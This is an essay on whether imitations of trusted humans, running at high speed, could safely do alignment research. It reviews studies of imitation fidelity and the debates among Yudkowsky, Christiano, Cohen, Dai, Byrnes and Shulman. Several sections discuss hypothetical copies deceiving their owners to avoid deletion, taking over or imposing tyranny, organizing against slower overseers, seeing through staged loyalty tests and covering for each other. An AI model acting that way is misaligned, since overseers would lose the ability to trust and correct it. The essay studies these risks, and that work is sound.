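Even a perfect imitation of a person wouldn't always give the answer that person gives, because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then asked them 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes. When the participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answers 81 percent of the time.

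The researchers then gave a language model each person's transcript and told it to answer as that person would. Its answers matched the person's 69 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for random guessing. Since 69 percent is about 85 percent of the participants' own score of 81 percent, the researchers reported a relative accuracy of 85 percent. A model given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71 percent by the same measure, so the interview added about 14 points.

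A revised version of the study used Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. The model's answers matched a person's 73 percent of the time when it had both the interview and the person's other survey answers, and 61 percent of the time when it had only demographic facts. People matched their own earlier answers 80 percent of the time. On this survey, the additional personal information closed 12 of the 19 percentage points between the demographic predictions and people's consistency with themselves.

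Interviews and surveys did not help the model predict what people do when money is at stake. Participants also played five economic games, such as deciding how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's own choices differed by 0.21 on average when they played again. The model with interviews and surveys was off by 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.28 error from predicting the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values turn into behavior when there are incentives. This is a problem for the proposal because its safety depends on how the reference human acts, and her account of her values may be a poor guide to how she acts.

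New questions test an imitation harder than more questions from a familiar survey do. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) studied "digital twins", language models that receive information about a real person and answer as that person. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation.

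The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.629. The same model with no information about the person scored 0.734, so personal information supplied only about 12 percent of the improvement over random answers. Across people, the correlation between a twin's answers and its person's answers averaged 0.20, so the twins accounted for about 4 percent of the differences between people. High accuracy can therefore come mostly from knowing how people answer in general. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from personality questionnaires, where models often achieved low average error by staying close to population averages or to their own default answers.

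The two projects' results probably differ partly because the models had different amounts of information about the answers. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. Peng and colleagues deliberately included new kinds of questions. The projects also used different models and personal data, so the comparison is imperfect, but Peng and colleagues' weaker result comes from conditions closer to those an imitation would face in research.

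The twins' errors were also systematic. On questions with correct answers, they tended to answer correctly where their people didn't, and they failed to reproduce some well-known human departures from rational choice. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, richer personal information reduced seven of eight measured distortions, but not the tendency to play economic games too rationally. These imitations combine traits of the person with the underlying model's broader knowledge and default behavior. This is a different kind of error from making the person slightly duller, which worried Yudkowsky least.

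Training more directly on human behavior might reduce the underlying model's influence. In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained Llama, Meta's language model, to predict what people do in a large collection of psychology experiments. They called the result a foundation model of human cognition. But Peng and colleagues found that their twins did worse when built on Centaur than when built on OpenAI's GPT. They mention the older Llama model, the format of their questions and the unfamiliar tasks as possible reasons.

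Critics of Centaur object that predicting behavior doesn't show that a model thinks as people do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a path toward a model of behavior without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that a test of outputs alone can fail to distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. An imitation doesn't need to think like a person as long as it does what the person would do. But if it gets the right answers by a different process, its success on familiar experiments is weak evidence about what it will do in unfamiliar situations.

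Training a text predictor to be an assistant seems to make it worse at imitating people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites work with the Psych-201 benchmark that found this training systematically reduced the match with human behavior in several model families. A developer who wants a faithful imitation might therefore do better to start from the plain predictor.

Imitations seem more exact when tested in conversation. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built an imitation of one of the paper's authors from ten years of his personal messages. His friends and colleagues chatted with two players for up to ten minutes and tried to pick out the author. In 20 rounds with the author and the imitation, they picked the author 13 times. In 10 rounds with the imitation and a friend impersonating him, they picked the imitation 7 times. Neither result differs reliably from chance,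 and 13 out of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 43 to 82 percent. Even if the imitation had passed perfectly, that would show only that acquaintances couldn't detect a difference in a short chat, which isn't enough to solve Yudkowsky's problem.

### Tests of reasoning

Most of these tests use survey answers, simple choices or small talk. An imitation meant for alignment research has to reproduce expert reasoning on problems that the person it imitates hasn't yet considered.

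In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) asked 54 members of the public to explain their views on healthcare, surveillance and zoning. Models then had to infer what else each person believed, and how the person's opinion would shift with new information, such as a rule that cameras keep footage for only two days. On existing beliefs, the best models scored 7 to 9 points below people's own consistency of about 85 percent. They were further behind on changes of mind, where a longer interview transcript barely helped.

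Accuracy fell most when a model had to use a person's comments on one topic to infer their thinking on another. OpenAI's GPT-4o inferred beliefs with 75 percent accuracy from comments on the same topic and 59 percent from comments on a different one. For changes of mind, its accuracy fell from 63 to 45 percent. The researchers concluded that the models mainly matched associations within a topic instead of following how the person reasons.

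Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tested expert reasoning more directly, using a benchmark that covers 217 AI researchers. A model reads a researcher's earlier papers and then describes how that researcher would approach a problem from their most recent topic. Three senior doctoral students rated the results for 100 researchers. They judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had carried over the researcher's way of thinking in 2 percent of cases, and in 4 percent when it also had papers on the recent topic. The figures for Alibaba's Qwen-3-235B were 0 and 1 percent. With earlier papers alone, the models most often just reused the researcher's old methods.

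Gu and colleagues got a result much like the block robot's when they further trained a small model on the work of all the researchers together. Its wording, which was easy to copy, moved closer to theirs, but its reasoning matched theirs less well. Its score for sharing their basic premises, which another AI assigned on a five-point scale, fell from 3.5 to 2.7.

These ratings are a rough measure. The raters agreed with one another only moderately, and a person's way of thinking is hard to recognize in a short research plan. Predicting someone's next idea is also hard, and even a close colleague of the researcher might not score well either. The test measures whether a plan resembles the researcher's, not whether the plan is good. An imitation could miss the researcher's next idea and still produce one she could plausibly have had.

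All of these studies also used much thinner records than Cohen's household would supply. Park and colleagues' interviews averaged about 6,500 words, while a researcher who types 3,000 words a working day would produce more than 100 times as much in a year. Adding more of the same material may not help much, since survey accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent when Park and colleagues deleted 80 percent of each transcript. But a record of research as it happens would include failed attempts and the reasons for abandoning them, which interviews and published papers mostly leave out.

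## Can an imitation think for longer than the people it learned from?

A month at 100 times human speed would give each copy more than eight years to work on a single problem, but its builders would have almost no training examples that long. If a person worked 250 days a year for 40 years and all of it were recorded, the recordings would provide 10,000 examples of a day's work, 480 of a month's, and only five of eight years'. An imitation that runs for years therefore has to keep behaving like the person it imitates for much longer than nearly all of its training examples last.

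### People who live for one day

In 2018, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about a version of amplification in which each imitated person works for one day and then stops. Yudkowsky understood the limit to come from data, since the builders couldn't collect enough examples if each one took a person a month to produce. Larger jobs would have to pass among many imitated people, none of whom saw the whole job.

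Yudkowsky asked how such a group could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses information about how quickly slopes change without computing the full table of those changes. His one-day person is clever but knows only arithmetic in the morning and can learn some algebra by evening. He chose this invention because he knew of no simple metaphor that would let someone without calculus use it in a design. The group could still do the work by following instructions that none of its members understood, as a clerk could run a computer program by hand. But then nobody in the group could judge what the design was for, and their good intentions would have no effect on the result.

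Christiano granted that dividing up the work couldn't do better than letting one person think for as long as they liked, but he expected that people would eventually reach good enough answers even with only a short time each. He also thought a system becomes dangerous because of particular optimization pressures inside it, so a group could be safe without any member seeing the whole. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far mental work can be split into pieces, and he proposed finding simple tasks on which the two of them made different predictions and running the experiment.

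Yudkowsky was less worried about people who live longer, and believed that "a civilization of Pauls could do nice things." His example is strongest when a subject takes longer to learn than a shift lasts. Notes help a lot if a worker can read them in an hour, but if the subject takes 100 days to learn even with perfect notes, every new worker ends a one-day shift 99 days short. An imitation running at 100 times human speed would get through about 3,000 such shifts in a month, but it could spend all of them relearning the first day's material.

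### How small departures add up

Longer shifts avoid that problem but give errors more time to build up. Suppose that at each step an imitation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something its reference human would not have done. The chance of at least one departure is then about 10 percent over 1,000 steps and more than 99.99 percent over 100,000. If a step is a minute of human thought, 100,000 steps amount to about ten months of office work. At 100 times human speed they take less than 17 hours, so the imitation could complete them all while its overseer is away from five in the afternoon until ten the next morning.

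Most departures from what the person would do would be harmless, such as an odd choice of word. The dangerous ones lead the imitation into situations that its training data don't cover, a problem known as distribution shift. A mathematician's records may contain no example of her continuing from a false lemma, because she catches her false lemmas. An imitation that misses one has no example of what she would do next, so it is more likely to go wrong again.

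Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the imitation's chance of error per step in the situations that the person herself would reach, and suppose that each step can cost at most one unit. Over T steps, the imitation then costs at most

εT²

more than the person would. It has T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T later steps. With ε at 1 in 10,000, the limit is one unit for 100 steps and 100 units for 1,000 steps, so a run ten times as long can do 100 times the damage.

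The classic remedy is to collect new examples from the situations the imitation gets into. In a method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the imitation acts, the person says what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the builders add her answers to the training data. If she could get back on course within ten steps of a mistake, the extra loss over 1,000 steps falls from as much as 100 units to about one. Christiano's suggestion of passing 1 percent of tasks to a human has the same advantage. But the person must be able to judge those situations, which becomes difficult when the imitation has been thinking for months.

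Later theory is kinder to plain copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that training with the ordinary logarithmic loss can avoid the quadratic growth. The loss adds up over a whole run, so a low total limits the chance that the imitation departs anywhere in the run. In their simplest case, the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation and the learner can represent her exactly. The expected shortfall is then roughly

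R × (complexity of the learner) / (number of recorded runs),

where R is the most that a whole run can gain or lose. The number of steps doesn't appear, so if R stays fixed, longer runs need no more examples than shorter ones.

But these examples have to be as long as the runs in which the imitation will work. With a complexity of 100, the 10,000 recorded days of one career would limit the shortfall to about 1 percent of R on day-long tasks. The same career contains only five examples of eight-year tasks, so the formula gives 20 times R, which doesn't limit the shortfall at all. Records from many people would help, and so would starting from a model that already encodes a lot of information about people. The theory removes an unnecessary penalty for length, but it gives no bound for an imitation that has to run longer than its examples.

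### Calling in a person who hasn't kept up

One version of Cohen's scheme calls in people when it expects to learn from them, which should happen mostly in unfamiliar situations. Between calls, the system draws its actions from many models of the household, weighted by how well each has predicted so far. It revises the weights only after the people have acted.

Wei Dai pointed out that if the system used a different model for each action, it might report good weather and then bad weather when asked again. Cohen's fix was to use the same model until a person next steps in, although answers from before and after that point could still contradict each other.

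Dai's objection about speed is harder to answer. If the imitation works much faster than people, the people who step in can't have seen everything it has seen. Cohen accepted this and withdrew his idea that the imitations might learn new skills from a textbook. He thought the people could manage by reviewing the last 100 actions or so, helped by good comments in the work. If an action takes a minute of thought and people choose one action in a thousand, almost 17 hours of thinking pass between their turns, and the review covers only the last hour and 40 minutes.

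Even a perfect imitation would then resemble a programmer who forgets everything after each step and has only her notes to go on. Cohen agreed, and added that one step could be a large chunk of the program. Steps that large make routine programming look possible. Forgetting is a much greater handicap in research, where a person spends months forming a sense of which approaches are promising and couldn't write most of it down.

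The real memories of the people being imitated also cause a problem. Someone who has just stepped in to choose an action remembers doing so. A model that wrongly assumes she always remembers the last action will predict her well right after a human turn, so each human turn can lead to such models being ranked highest. Dai suspected that a system able to foresee this would ask for help at every step. He and Cohen settled on giving the models a record of which actions were human, so that their predictions can account for her memories.

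Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) gave the idea a formal basis in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their guarantee covers a single run that never restarts, whereas most earlier guarantees assumed a task that restarts, so that a mistake in one run can't affect the next. The imitator considers every model of the person that is still plausible, gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it, and asks the person with the remaining probability. Suppose three plausible models put the chance that she sends a message at 50, 40 and 30 percent, and the chance that she waits at 50, 60 and 70 percent. The imitator sends the message with a probability of 30 percent, waits with a probability of 50 percent, and asks her with the remaining 20 percent.

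If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the person it imitates would. It therefore never takes an action on its own that she would never take. The builders choose a threshold α, which sets how improbable a model must be before the imitator drops it. If the true model starts with probability w, the chance that the imitator ever drops it is at most α/w. With w at 1 in 1,000 and α at 1 in 100,000, that limit is 1 percent. A lower α is safer, but the imitator then keeps more models and asks her more questions.

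If an event would have been very unlikely over a whole run with the person acting throughout, the main theorem limits how likely the imitator can make it, even if nobody thought of the event in advance. Unlike an average score, this limit covers rare disasters, which were Yudkowsky's main worry about inexact imitations. The imitator also asks for help less and less often as it learns.

The guarantee holds only if the true model is among those considered, the person can answer whenever asked, and far more computation is available than any real machine has. It also assumes that she chooses each action by applying a fixed rule to the history so far. Someone who has read only the last 100 actions still fits that description, so the theorem can hold for Dai's amnesiac. It would then guarantee behavior close to the amnesiac's, which may be safe but not much use for research.

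### Copying what someone knows or how she learns

A researcher who has spent eight years on a problem understands things that nobody understood when she began. An imitation could replace those years only if it learned as she would have. Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera and a physicist by training, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes 2026) that training by imitation can't achieve this. He thinks language models are good at imitating a person, Joe, as he is today and as he would be after a month of studying category theory. But he doesn't think they can imitate Joe's learning during that month well enough to also imitate him spending years on a field that appears nowhere in the training data.

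His reason is that the builders freeze the model. Training stores what a network knows in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and these normally stay fixed once the network is in use. A person's brain keeps changing as they learn, so to imitate that learning, a frozen network would have to reproduce the effects of all those lasting changes in the temporary activity that each input sets off.

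Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns an Atari game by adjusting its own weights over millions of steps, while a second network learns to predict its moves. An ideal predictor that could consider every possible program would discover the first program's learning rule and run it. A real network can only find the closest match among the things it can do with fixed weights. Byrnes accepts that such a network can mimic a few steps of learning within its context (the text in front of it), but he sees no practical way for it to mimic millions of steps that build on each other.

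In an earlier exchange, Byrnes proposed a test with AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. The test would train AlphaZero to a rating of 2500, the level of a human grandmaster, and record how it improved. An ordinary network would then be trained on those records and frozen, to see whether it could continue the improvement to 3500. A player at 3500 would take about 99.7 percent of the points from one at 2500. Byrnes felt very strongly that the network would fail, and he saw a person's progress from confusion to expertise as the same general kind of improvement.

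Byrnes was arguing with the alignment researcher Cole Wyeth, whose *Alignment Proposal* relies on imitation. In Wyeth's plan, a person takes advice from a slightly smarter AI under rules meant to make the advice safe to use, a new system learns to imitate the pair, and the process repeats. Wyeth at first agreed that the chess test would fail. When Byrnes explained that he also meant future imitation methods, Wyeth said it would work, provided the imitator could play about as many games as AlphaZero does.

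Wyeth argued that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too. He also argued that nobody can build the AI he fears most without solving continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use, and he saw no reason why imitation should lag far behind once somebody had solved it. Byrnes answered that the solution might not involve imitation. For example, if no human had ever played Go, imitation would be useless for making a Go program, but AlphaZero's method would still work.

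Byrnes and Wyeth disagreed less after Byrnes published his 2026 post. Wyeth agreed that a frozen network with a long context probably wouldn't be enough, but leaned toward betting that occasionally retraining the model on its own reasoning would be. He also described an imitation whose weights keep changing in use, under a learning rule selected by training on human behavior. Byrnes granted that this could work in principle, if the builders had already written down a family of learning rules that included the human one. He had said earlier that building a machine that learns like a person would require reverse-engineering the brain. A project that has to do that is moving from imitation back toward emulation.

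Byrnes asked why anyone who built such an imitation of Joe shouldn't run a million copies at 100 times normal speed and have them work on AI risk. Wyeth, who supports imitation in this debate, also doubts very long runs, but for a different reason. He replied that it may be hard to imitate a person faithfully for 1,000 years, and that the right behavior isn't even clear, since no one has lived that long. He considered a faithful copy at ten times human speed very promising but expensive, and worried that it would be too slow.

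### Notes, textbooks and new weights

The simplest objection to Byrnes, raised by several readers of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, is that a model can write notes. He answered by imagining a model whose training data contains no trace of linear algebra but whose context contains linear algebra textbooks. He predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. A student who started out just as ignorant would change as she read, and after a few weeks she would understand them. A model with frozen weights doesn't change, so it has to process the same text it can't understand each time it produces a word, and its notes only add to that text.

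One reader replied that a model might learn to write explanations suited to itself, and then grasp in one pass what had taken it many passes to work out. Byrnes doubted that any text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never met a matrix. Nobody has run the experiment, but the reader agreed that present models would fail it, so the two disagreed mainly about whether larger models and more training would change that. As the reader pointed out, training for results could teach a model to write such explanations, but the model would then have learned that skill from something other than imitation.

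Some readers challenged Byrnes by citing experiments that trained networks on records of other programs learning. He replied that these experiments seldom separate learning a skill from learning how to learn. Someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video-game boss may then do it in two, because they have seen what works. A clean test would cut off the records while the teacher was still improving and check whether the imitator went on to do better than anything it had seen. Byrnes found no paper that reported this. One reader trained a small network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines, using records of 50 steps, and reported that it kept learning successfully until step 100. The network therefore kept learning for longer than its examples lasted, but the problem was so simple that it only had to track how often each machine had paid.

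If Byrnes is right, the builders could still update their imitation by having the reference human study its results for a month and then retraining it on her. The new version would understand what she had learned, but she would have learned it at human speed. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a research project consists of learning that only she can do, speeding up the imitation can't make the project more than ten times faster.

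The alternative is to add another way of learning. *Alignment Proposal* bases its case for the safety of imitation on *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, in which Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitation learners would likely not cause human extinction. Byrnes objects that this argument stops applying once something other than imitation shapes the system. He imagines a Pac-Man program that learns from people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps improving by training on the score, it will soon stop being kind. Even with imitation alone, the imitated person's values may change over a long run, as a real person's might.

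*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method that falls between these options. It uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a task and an expert's demonstration, while the student is given only the task. The student attempts the task, and training moves its predictions on that attempt toward the teacher's. This puts what the demonstration taught into the weights without anyone having to define a reward. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it also gets practice in situations its own mistakes create. But the method still needs an expert to demonstrate the task, which isn't possible when the task is to discover something nobody knows yet.

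Any such method must deal with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill as it learns a new one. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* points out that networks that forget when they learn two tasks in turn can often do both well after learning them together, so limited capacity is usually not the cause. The paper uses training to find the learning procedure itself, which is close to what Wyeth hopes imitation could do. Forgetting would also be a safety problem, because an imitation that learned for eight simulated years would need to keep its reference human's caution as well as her mathematical skill.

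### Evidence from long tasks

AI systems already do work that takes people many hours. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 16 hours or more, and said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Sixteen hours is longer than Christiano's one-day people would work.

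A horizon of 16 hours is short compared with eight years. If the model were equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, a 50 percent chance of success at 16 hours would mean about 80 percent at five hours and 0.1 percent at 160 hours, which is a month of office work. This assumption is crude, because a model that corrects its mistakes can do better on long tasks than it predicts. METR estimated in January 2026 that horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024. If that trend continued, seven more doublings would bring the horizon from 16 hours to a full working year in less than two years.

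Byrnes doesn't accept success on tasks of this kind as evidence of learning. He estimates that today's models may have seen more code than a person could read in 100 years without sleep. He argues that someone with that background could do METR's eight-hour tasks by recombining what they already knew. This is plausible for software, where most problems resemble earlier ones. The objection is hard to test with ordinary tasks, since a longer task doesn't necessarily require new ideas.

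These models are also a poor guide to what imitation alone could do, because their developers also trained them for results. In that training, a model acts for long stretches, faces the consequences of its own mistakes, and earns reward when it recovers. Records of a competent person don't provide this practice. An imitation could get it from human corrections instead, but each correction takes time from someone who has to understand what the imitation was doing. METR's horizons don't show how much of the models' ability to complete long tasks comes from imitating people and how much from training for results.

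## Would a trusted person stay trustworthy when copied and sped up?

An imitation that stays faithful however long it runs will do what its reference human would do, which is reassuring only if she would behave well in its place. Nobody has lived for centuries, worked alongside a million copies of themselves or discovered that they are software. If great power would corrupt her, it will corrupt a faithful imitation too, and more accurate training won't prevent that.

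### Values that have met few situations

Wei Dai named such failures "human safety problems" in 2018. He argued that human values are probably as vulnerable to distribution shift as AI systems are. He came to think that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, with a lot of bad behavior all around it. Earlier, he had thought that human flaws were like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases. *Human safety problem*, a wiki page on the idea, quotes a comparison of a human to a badly designed AI that is full of security holes and has passed tests on only a narrow range of inputs.

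Dai described several ways a person could leave the safe region. People could gain power faster than they mature morally. New technology could tempt them more strongly than video games and social media do now. An AI trying to help someone work out her values could produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Others could also use AI to manipulate her deliberately. Dai expected attackers to have the advantage, because they can easily check whether she has changed her mind, while a defender has to tell manipulation from useful information. An imitation would be even easier to attack, because anyone able to question it and restart it could try 10,000 arguments on the same state of mind. An argument that worked would probably work on every copy in that state.

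One commenter thought that instinct protects people from the dangers of reflection. Someone's grand theory of society may imply that she should kill a whole class of people, but she feels instinctively that this is wrong. Dai replied that instincts also come from a narrow range of experience. He asked how someone would instinctively feel about shutting down a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures had evolved by accident, and whether it would matter if the player saved the game first but never meant to resume it. He later came to see instinct and explicit reasoning as checks on each other, although both can be wrong in the same direction. An imitation that reasons about one problem for a century relies on that check more than any person has.

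Other researchers disputed how serious this is. One pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one in which humans evolved. Christiano agreed that people behave badly in some situations, but said he disagreed mildly with Dai about how important the problem is and how much present work could do about it. Dai has said he would love to see evidence of how serious the problem is.

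As a partial remedy, he also suggested that an emulated person could live in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, with other people for company and out of reach of manipulators. The builders of an imitation control everything it sees, so they could do something similar. But a researcher needs new results to work on, and even one working in a quiet office will, after a few decades of thought, have ideas that nobody has had before.

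### What a copy would believe about itself

Cohen's imitations would usually believe they were ordinary people, because the system learns to type what the people in his house type, and those people know they are human. If the imitation's inputs look like theirs, he wrote, any conscious being inside it will think it is a real human. It will feel rested after time off that nobody simulated, and a good enough imitation will have false memories of a childhood.

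This works less well for managers. Dai pointed out that an imitation managing other imitations will probably suspect that it is one too. Nobody in the training records has ever correctly concluded that she was an imitation. He asked whether the imitation might panic, or whether some managers might want to take over the world and reshape it to fit their own ideals.

Cohen answered that the right test was what the real people do when the system calls them in to choose an action. If they don't try to take over the world, a good imitation of them shouldn't either. He accepted that an imitation would start to suspect it was software wherever the real people would, but he didn't believe that well-adjusted people would kill everyone, however strange their situation became. He considered these worries minor compared with the usual dangers of advanced AI.

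His test is useful for any situation the builders can put a real person into, such as having a large budget, a staff of imitations or a chance to abuse her position. But they can't turn her into a copy. She knows she will go home in the evening, and if they ask her to act as though she were software, they will record how she behaves when pretending.

A copy that knew it was a copy could also behave differently without panicking. In a discussion of Christiano's work, Dai suggested that a simulated person might act selfishly for its simulated self instead of the real one. For example, a copy that expects its owner to delete it has a reason to deceive the owner, unlike the reference human.

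Loneliness may be easier to prevent, because copying a group together would keep its friendships intact. In *Help Me Imagine*, the economist Robin Hanson asks readers how they would feel if they lived in a close community of up to a few hundred people and a hundred exact copies of it had existed for about five years. Cohen's household is already a small group that could be copied together.

### Good people in a vast organization

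Yudkowsky considered Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman reasonably aligned, and would more or less accept either of them holding "the keys to the universe" because he expected them to give the keys back later. But he doubted that an imitation could easily be accurate enough to remain a good person under odd strains, such as becoming part of an enormous bureaucracy of copies.

These views are compatible because someone in control can see what she is deciding, while a copy in the bureaucracy, like Yudkowsky's one-day workers, may see too little of the work for her good intentions to make a difference. Yudkowsky added that letting good people break the rules when their conscience objects wouldn't help if they couldn't tell which rules served a bad purpose.

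Cohen's firm would give its managers a better view of the whole, but it would also give them most of the power. If the managers were copies running at 100 times human speed and held that power for one calendar year, they would have a subjective century to get used to it.

Cohen and Hutter argue that a system that gained total control over humanity and accepted human extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, because no human has ever gained such control and very few would accept extinction if they did. The claim about extinction is stronger because it concerns what people want. The absence of total control is partly due to a lack of opportunity, since nobody in history could work 100 times faster than everyone else or appear in a million places at once. The argument also covers only extinction. Many rulers have wanted their subjects alive and obedient, and a faithful imitation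 of such a person could establish a permanent tyranny.

Cohen argued in the earlier exchange that small errors in an imitation's values would not be disastrous, partly because even imitations in charge would pursue their goals as people do, lazily and with common sense. This reason applies to faithful imitations too. Most people in ordinary jobs probably do behave this way, but they are easygoing partly because they get tired and have little time. A well-rested copy with centuries ahead of it would not have those limits.

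### Governing billions of workers

Dai asked why seven billion imitations that were together capable of taking over the world wouldn't be a potential catastrophe. Cohen replied that real humans could stay in control because whoever supplies the inputs "has an arsenal of carrots and sticks." The builders only have to pair certain inputs with real events in the household where they collect the data. For example, they could always show a particular message on the screen before a good dinner. An imitation that later receives the message will behave like someone who expects a good dinner, even though the builders don't have to provide one.

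He called the combination of rewards and punishments that take almost no resources, control over information and automatic surveillance "a dictator's dream". Since keeping the copies happy would take only a little computation, he thought such a system could probably be controlled. He said the problem would then resemble maintaining a power structure over a vast number of humans more than AI alignment, and that history suggests it is solvable.

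Dai didn't think anyone had found a very robust solution. He added that maintaining such a power structure would become a human safety problem for the real humans, because it might corrupt their values. Cohen's reply addressed the plan's feasibility more than this objection.

Dai's argument is stronger. Governments have kept order over large populations for centuries, but coups and revolutions have overthrown many of them. The people governing the copies would also be slower than the copies. While those people slept for eight hours, copies running at 100 times human speed would have 33 days to organize. Cohen's rewards also work best on copies that believe the dinner is coming, so the operators would have to keep deceiving workers they had chosen for honesty and intelligence. A decent person who found out would have good reason to resist. The proposal began with one trusted person, but it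 now also depends on the character of the people giving her copies orders.

Much of the danger depends on what the copies are used for. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* examines the concern that AIs with strange, inhuman motives would turn catastrophic in unfamiliar situations. He takes the concern seriously but finds it less worrying for AIs of intermediate ability, which he considers the most important for making later AI safe. In the argument he examines, disaster requires both bad motives and the ability to take over the world. A thousand copies writing research papers are much further from having that ability than seven billion copies policing everyone. If the research copies' values fail under strain, the most likely result is bad research, provided that people check it before acting on it.

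### What the emulation debate adds

People who studied brain emulation had already asked how copying minds would affect loyalty and values. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favor "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members were willing to die for the group's aims.

The advantage comes mainly from being able to copy and delete emulations freely. An owner could save an emulation at its most alert, copy that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold. A member of a superorganism would accept deletion, but an emulation that cared about its own survival would resist. If owners kept making copies until wages barely covered the cost of the computers, even a modest advantage in output could let the emulations that accept deletion push wages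 below what the others need to keep running.

The same techniques could keep copies trustworthy. Shulman proposed testing their loyalty with psychological examinations, staged situations and direct inspection of their software. The owner would then save the version that passed and replace each working copy with a fresh one before its values could drift. This answers much of the worry about centuries of subjective time, but it also prevents any copy from thinking continuously for that long. If an owner resets a copy after every month of thinking, a copy running at 100 times human speed lasts about seven hours and can pass on what it has learned only through notes.

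Copies can be tested more thoroughly than any employer could test a human candidate. If 10,000 copies each got a staged chance to seize power and none took it, we could be 95 percent confident that the true rate in such situations is below about 3 in 10,000. But in a million copies, that still allows for up to about 300 that would take the chance. The test also provides little evidence about copies that see through the staging, or about situations that nobody thought to stage.

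Shulman saw that copies of one saved state could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force, perhaps with one copy to watch every other resident, much as Cohen later imagined. Their uniform loyalty could enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism." A human dictator has to worry that some soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Copies of one person in the same saved state would either nearly all refuse or nearly all obey, so a great deal depends on who is copied.

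Shulman suggested that rival states that didn't trust each other could use joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side. The teams would send only short, public messages, and any member could alert the outside world. A laboratory could similarly have imitations of different people watch one another, since copies of the same person may be too willing to cover for each other. Hanson expected a similar problem. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a society of emulations, or "ems", in which all the ems that descend from one human form a clan (*Robin Hanson's Ems*, 2016). His blog post *Cooperate or Specialize* predicts that firms and cities will watch for nepotism within clans and avoid relying too heavily on any one of them.

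Hanson was skeptical of superorganisms. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observed that organisms and teams share values on a small scale, but nations do so much less. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge again, so an owner who keeps returning to one saved version loses what the copies learned. He also thought that making minds more loyal would weaken other qualities, such as mental agility. Property rights and contracts seemed cheaper to him. Before its creation, an em could agree to start with certain resources and to have its life end when it could no longer pay for it.

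Writing for Econlib in 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan doubted that ems would respect human property for long. He supposed, for illustration, that each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity. If ems lived through millennia in one human year, he calculated, the chance would be about 40 percent per year, which implies about 100 generations a year. At 100 times human speed, a year contains only about four generations of 25 years, so the same assumption gives about 2 percent a year and 33 percent over 20 years. Resetting the copies would interrupt this succession of generations.

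Caplan didn't expect a revolt, because he thought owners would copy humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expected at most about a thousand originals, so owners could be very selective. An AI laboratory could be just as selective when choosing a reference human. But someone who never questions her employer is unlikely to refuse a harmful order, and may not be good at finding flaws in her employer's AI.

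Shulman's talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* applied those pressures to intelligent software that owners can copy cheaply, whether or not it came from scanning a brain. Selection has little effect on copies of a frozen imitation, because they all start out the same. It has more effect if the owner trains 1,000 variants, keeps the most productive and repeats the process. The best of 1,000 is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average in productivity. If caution had a correlation of −0.1 with productivity, and each variant passed on its traits fully, a round would reduce caution by about 0.32 standard deviations, and ten rounds by 3.2. An owner could lose most of the imitation's caution this way without meaning to. Shulman advised choosing, testing and cultivating the first emulations for benevolence, before competition had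 much time to change them.

### What people might owe the copies

Cohen considered the welfare of his seven billion workers as well as how to control them. He said a world containing simulated people who might experience imprisonment was already "teetering at the edge of existential catastrophe". He thought careful design of the training data could avoid this, and he wanted the people in the house to be happy. But he was "pretty uncertain about things to do with consciousness."

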